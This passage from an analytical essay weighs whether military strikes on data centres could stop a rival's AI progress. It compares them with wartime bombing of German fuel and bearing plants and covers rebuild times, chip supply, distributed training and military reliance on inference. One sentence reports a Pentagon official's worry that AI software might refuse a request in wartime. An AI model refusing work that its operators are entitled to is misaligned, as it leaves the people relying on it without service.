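Foreign data centres are the other main substitute. The Modern War Institute describes heavy investment by American, Chinese and other firms in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. A country that lost its own sites could rent capacity there, and its enemy would have to attack a neutral state to prevent it. Germany had the same protection when it bought ball bearings from factories in neutral Sweden.

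Sweden made its own bearings, though, while Malaysia's data centres use imported chips, most of them American-designed. The United States could probably shut Chinese customers out of many foreign sites by changing its export rules. In their article on Johor, Vogt and Kollars think China could likewise use diplomatic pressure to deny American firms access to sites in the region. Either government could thus cut off its rival's substitute compute without attacking anything.

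### How long replacement takes

For a country that can buy chips, the building takes longer to replace than the chips inside it. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months after delivery to start earning revenue from hardware, and by late that year it needed only weeks. Epoch AI (2025) found that builders take up to two years to complete the largest data center campuses.

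Electricity could take even longer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more to the American grid take over 55 months. Developers often avoid part of the wait by generating power on site, though Epoch knew of no data centre that planned to produce more than a gigawatt this way. But the 55 months applies to new connections in peacetime. A company rebuilding on the same land might keep its old connection, and a government could move it to the front of the queue, so recovery is more likely to take one to two years.

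That is far longer than the 83 days estimated for Leuna, and the slower recovery helps an attacker. In the simple model used for the oil plants, holding a site to 9 per cent of normal output takes five or six attacks a year if the site takes a year to recover, and about three if it takes two years. Holding 86 sites to that level would take between 240 and 480 attacks a year and leave more than half of the world's AI compute untouched.

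China's difficulty would be getting chips. It cannot freely buy the best American ones, and its main domestic supplier, Huawei, makes very few by comparison. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 200 times as much total computing power. For 2028 it estimates 11 times the memory and nine times the computing per gigabyte, or about 100 times the total.

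The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that Huawei could raise production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not make half as much computing power as Nvidia. It also estimates that if Washington allowed the export of 3 million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The article argues for keeping export controls, which is a reason to stress China's weakness, but Epoch's figures support its conclusion.

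China would therefore take years to replace a large loss of chips unless it could import or smuggle them. Its position resembles Japan's under the blockade, except that China's existing chips will keep working without imports. Japan's aluminium plants used up bauxite every day and shut down soon after the shipments stopped.

### Reaching the sites again

Modern data centres are easy to find and hit. Most sit above ground, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, and the planned Stargate campus in the Emirates was to cover ten square miles, more than eight times the area of the German synthetic fuel plant at Leuna. Poor bombing accuracy, which ruined many raids in 1943, is no longer the main obstacle.

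A much bigger difference is that the Allies controlled the air over Leuna, while no attacker controls it over the United States or China. The Modern War Institute expects that placing data centres inside large countries will protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

The drone campaigns of 2026 show that an attacker can sometimes hit its targets without air superiority. Ukraine hit several Russian sites in a week although Russia had the larger air force. But Russia was already using most of its conventional strength against Ukraine, so Ukraine had little left to lose by escalating. A nuclear power attacking another in peacetime would risk far more, and it might get only one attempt.

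### Fuel, chips and weights

An army needs a constant supply of fuel from refineries because its tanks and aircraft burn it. Training a model does not use up chips, so by the Enemy Objectives Unit's arithmetic, the installed chips would last for years after production stopped.

However, a country whose production of AI compute was halted would fall behind. If the world's stock tripled in 2025, two-thirds of the compute at the end of that year was less than a year old. At that rate, the country would stay at its present level while others tripled theirs in a year.

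*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) distinguishes the quantity of computation from the rate at which chips perform it. Data centres cannot store inference for later use, just as Germany could not store electricity for its factories. So losing a data centre interrupts its users immediately, while losing a chip factory takes months or years to have an effect. As a target, AI compute combines the fastest and slowest effects found in the wartime record.

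The nearest equivalent to weights in a bombed factory may be the master jig against which Messerschmitt's suppliers checked their tools, but the comparison is loose because copying weights costs almost nothing. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion weights, or parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If one copy survives, the owner can run the model again on any suitable cluster without retraining it.

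This protection depends on having made the copy. Amazon and Yandex both lost customers' data that existed in only one place. A company that had spent billions of dollars on a model would have little excuse for keeping only one copy, though each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal it.

### Training across several sites

German manufacturers could split aircraft production among many workshops because wings and fuselages only had to come together at final assembly. Training a model is harder to split because the chips have to exchange information throughout. In the usual method, each group of chips works on a different portion of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. All the groups then combine their results and update the model before starting the next step, so one slow or broken group can hold up the rest.

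*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 paper on governance, distinguishes between the two kinds of training in its title. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites, while decentralised training pools the computers of many independent owners. A government trying to protect its leading AI project would mainly be interested in distributed training, which is also much closer to the scale of today's best models.

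Epoch has worked out how much splitting a very large training run across many sites would add to its length and cost. Its example links 23 American sites with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre and uses 10 gigawatts to train a model for 100 days. The run needs about 1.8 million updates, so each update takes about 4.8 seconds. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the data brings the total for each exchange to about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, training would take less than 5 per cent longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings.

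No company has demonstrated anything on this scale. The required link would carry 30 times as much data as a major transatlantic cable. The example also leaves out how hard it would be to get building permits in many places and keep the whole network running. Still, companies have begun moving in this direction. By March 2025 Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

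Without such a network, sites have to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the overall change. This cuts communication 500-fold, but the copies drift apart and the result is slightly worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one group of chips to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much to get the same model. If the same penalty applies at every eightfold increase, n groups need

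1.5^(log8 n)

times as much computation as a single cluster:

| Separate groups of chips | Computation needed for the same result |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 23 | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 2.5 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times |

Only the first row is based on experiments. In Epoch's fibre network, 23 well-connected sites lose less than 5 per cent, whereas 23 poorly connected sites might need 80 per cent more computation. Dispersed data centres depend on their cables as Germany's dispersed aircraft plants depended on railways, but the data centres could keep working, less efficiently, if their connections became much slower.

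These are the largest relevant runs with published details:

| Run | Size of model | How far apart the chips were |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | Not published | Several nearby buildings |
| Nvidia test, 2025 | 340 billion parameters | Two data centres 1,000 km apart |
| DiLoCoX, 2025 | Over 100 billion | Separate clusters with slow links |
| SparseLoCo, 2025 | 72 billion | Spread over the public internet |

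*DiLoCoX* (2025) describes its model as the largest trained on decentralised clusters, while *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), the SparseLoCo paper, claims the largest collaborative run, at seven times the size of the previous largest. These records are probably for different kinds of training run, because SparseLoCo let outsiders join over the internet.

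Neither was close to the frontier. By the usual rule of thumb (six calculations per parameter for each word or word fragment of training data), SparseLoCo's 72-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10^23 calculations. Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, over 1,000 times as many. The compute used in training runs over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models, but Epoch doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A government with its own large data centres would not have that problem.

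*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, also deals with sites that drop out. Its method lets each group of chips train without waiting for the others. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are working, and a group that fails catches up when it returns. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single cluster that could shrink to exclude failed chips did useful work 40 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for 16 independent groups.

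The team designed this method for hardware failures, and its real experiments used only thousands of chips. The simulated failures were also scattered and temporary, whereas an attack might remove a whole site for a year. But the principle should still apply. If one of 16 equal sites were lost, the other 15 could continue training the same model at about fifteen-sixteenths of the original speed, without returning to an earlier saved version.

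Newer training methods make dispersal even easier. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, and much of the work is generating attempted answers. This is inference, so computers far apart can do it with little communication. The AI company Prime Intellect used more than 800 groups of computers this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

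Epoch still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because these are simpler to run and can support any future training method. German aircraft firms resisted dispersal for similar reasons until bombing forced them to move. AI companies may disperse earlier, since power shortages are already pushing them to use several sites.

### Underground and defended sites

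Heat makes burying an AI data centre difficult. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent to a site's power needs. Clancy and Naugle note that the densest racks of AI chips already need liquid cooling. An underground site would have to bring in as much power as a city uses and remove the same amount of heat, so it could not be very secret.

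The cost of building underground may be less of an obstacle than it was in 1944. Messerschmitt's underground plant at Kematen cost about 13 times as much per square foot as its forest factory at Gauting. But in Epoch's 10-gigawatt example, the servers cost at least $150 billion, much more than the buildings, so doubling construction costs would add less than 40 per cent to the total. Time could matter more, because a developer who spends an extra year digging may fall behind a competitor who builds above ground.

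A government can also defend its sites with missiles, guns and electronic jamming, as it defends air bases, but dispersing the sites makes them harder to defend. Germany could give Leuna hundreds of anti-aircraft guns because it was one plant, but it could not have protected 23 smaller plants equally well. A country has to choose between a few strongly defended campuses and many weakly defended ones, and the better choice depends on whether it expects a handful of expensive missiles or hundreds of cheap drones.

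### What could still retaliate

Most proposals to strike AI compute aim to prevent what a rival might be able to do in a few years, but any retaliation would come from forces the rival already has.

A strike on data centres would leave the rival's nuclear weapons intact, along with the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them. Its army, navy and air force would also survive, with their ammunition and fuel. Unlike data centres, these forces can move when threatened, as the United States showed when it withdrew B-1 bombers from Britain in October 2026.

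Trained models would survive too, as long as copies of their weights did. The rival could run them on whatever chips remained, including those in military computers, foreign data centres and weapons. Inference can run on far fewer chips than training needs, so a country that could no longer train its next model might still have plenty of compute to use its current one for planning, intelligence or cyberattacks.

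Supporters of MAIM want to act before superintelligence can overcome nuclear deterrence, which means acting while the rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning the AI race would give any country complete domination over the others. If it would not, the attacker would be risking nuclear war to prevent something less than total defeat.

### A rival that depends on inference

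The opposing case is strongest for a country whose armed forces already rely on large data centres. Inference there would be more like fuel or radio than a factory's output. Commanders would use it to sort through satellite images, choose targets, direct drones and detect cyberattacks. They could not stockpile it, so they would notice within minutes if it stopped, without the months of delay that protected Germany's forces from the loss of ball bearings.

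Some current and retired American officials already worry that AI software or computing power could fall short in a war. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that AI-powered software helped the United States and Israel strike thousands of targets in the first days of the Iran war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, recalled being alarmed that the software might fail or refuse a request during a similar conflict. David Deptula, a retired air force general, said that a shortage of data storage and computing could be "catastrophic".

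Michael was describing a dispute with Anthropic over its terms of use, and Deptula was arguing that America should build more data centres, so neither was assessing an enemy attack. But their comments show that some military work now depends on AI, and Clancy and Naugle think it plausible that states will target the data centres that serve an enemy's forces. They compare training to designing aircraft and inference to flying them every day. By that analogy, a training site as a target is like a design office, and an inference site is like an airfield.

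How much the forces would suffer depends on how large a share of the country's compute they need. Suppose that share is m and a strike destroys a fraction f of the total. If the government gives its forces first claim on the rest, they go short only if

m > 1 − f

If a country's armed forces needed less than 10 per cent of its AI compute, a strike that destroyed 90 per cent would not leave them short. No government publishes the share its forces need. Russia's decision to reserve 10 per cent of private data-centre capacity is a rough sign of what a country at war thinks it might need in addition to its own computers. If military use grew to 40 per cent, destroying just over 60 per cent would cause a shortage.

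The formula wrongly assumes that military work can move instantly. The surviving computers would need copies of the right models and data, secure connections to the forces and permission to handle secrets. In March 2026, Amazon's well-prepared commercial customers took a day or two to move their work. An army might lose its best targeting and intelligence tools for about as long, or longer if it had not practised moving.

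Interrupting inference for a day or two could be decisive if the strike opened a larger attack, because missiles or aircraft arriving during the confusion would face a slower and less well-informed defender. On its own, the interruption would achieve little, because the defender's forces would still be there when the software came back. Inference is therefore a good target in a war that has already begun, but a poor one for a state that wants to stop an AI project without starting a war.

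The interruption might even make retaliation more likely. A government that suddenly lost part of its ability to see and coordinate would have reason to fear that an attack on its nuclear forces was coming next, and it might decide to use those forces while it still could.

A country that recognised this dependence could also reduce it fairly cheaply. Computers can process separate inference requests largely independently, so the armed forces could spread the work over many small sites, keep spare capacity and put smaller models directly into drones and vehicles. An attacker would then have to destroy far more sites to get the same immediate effect.
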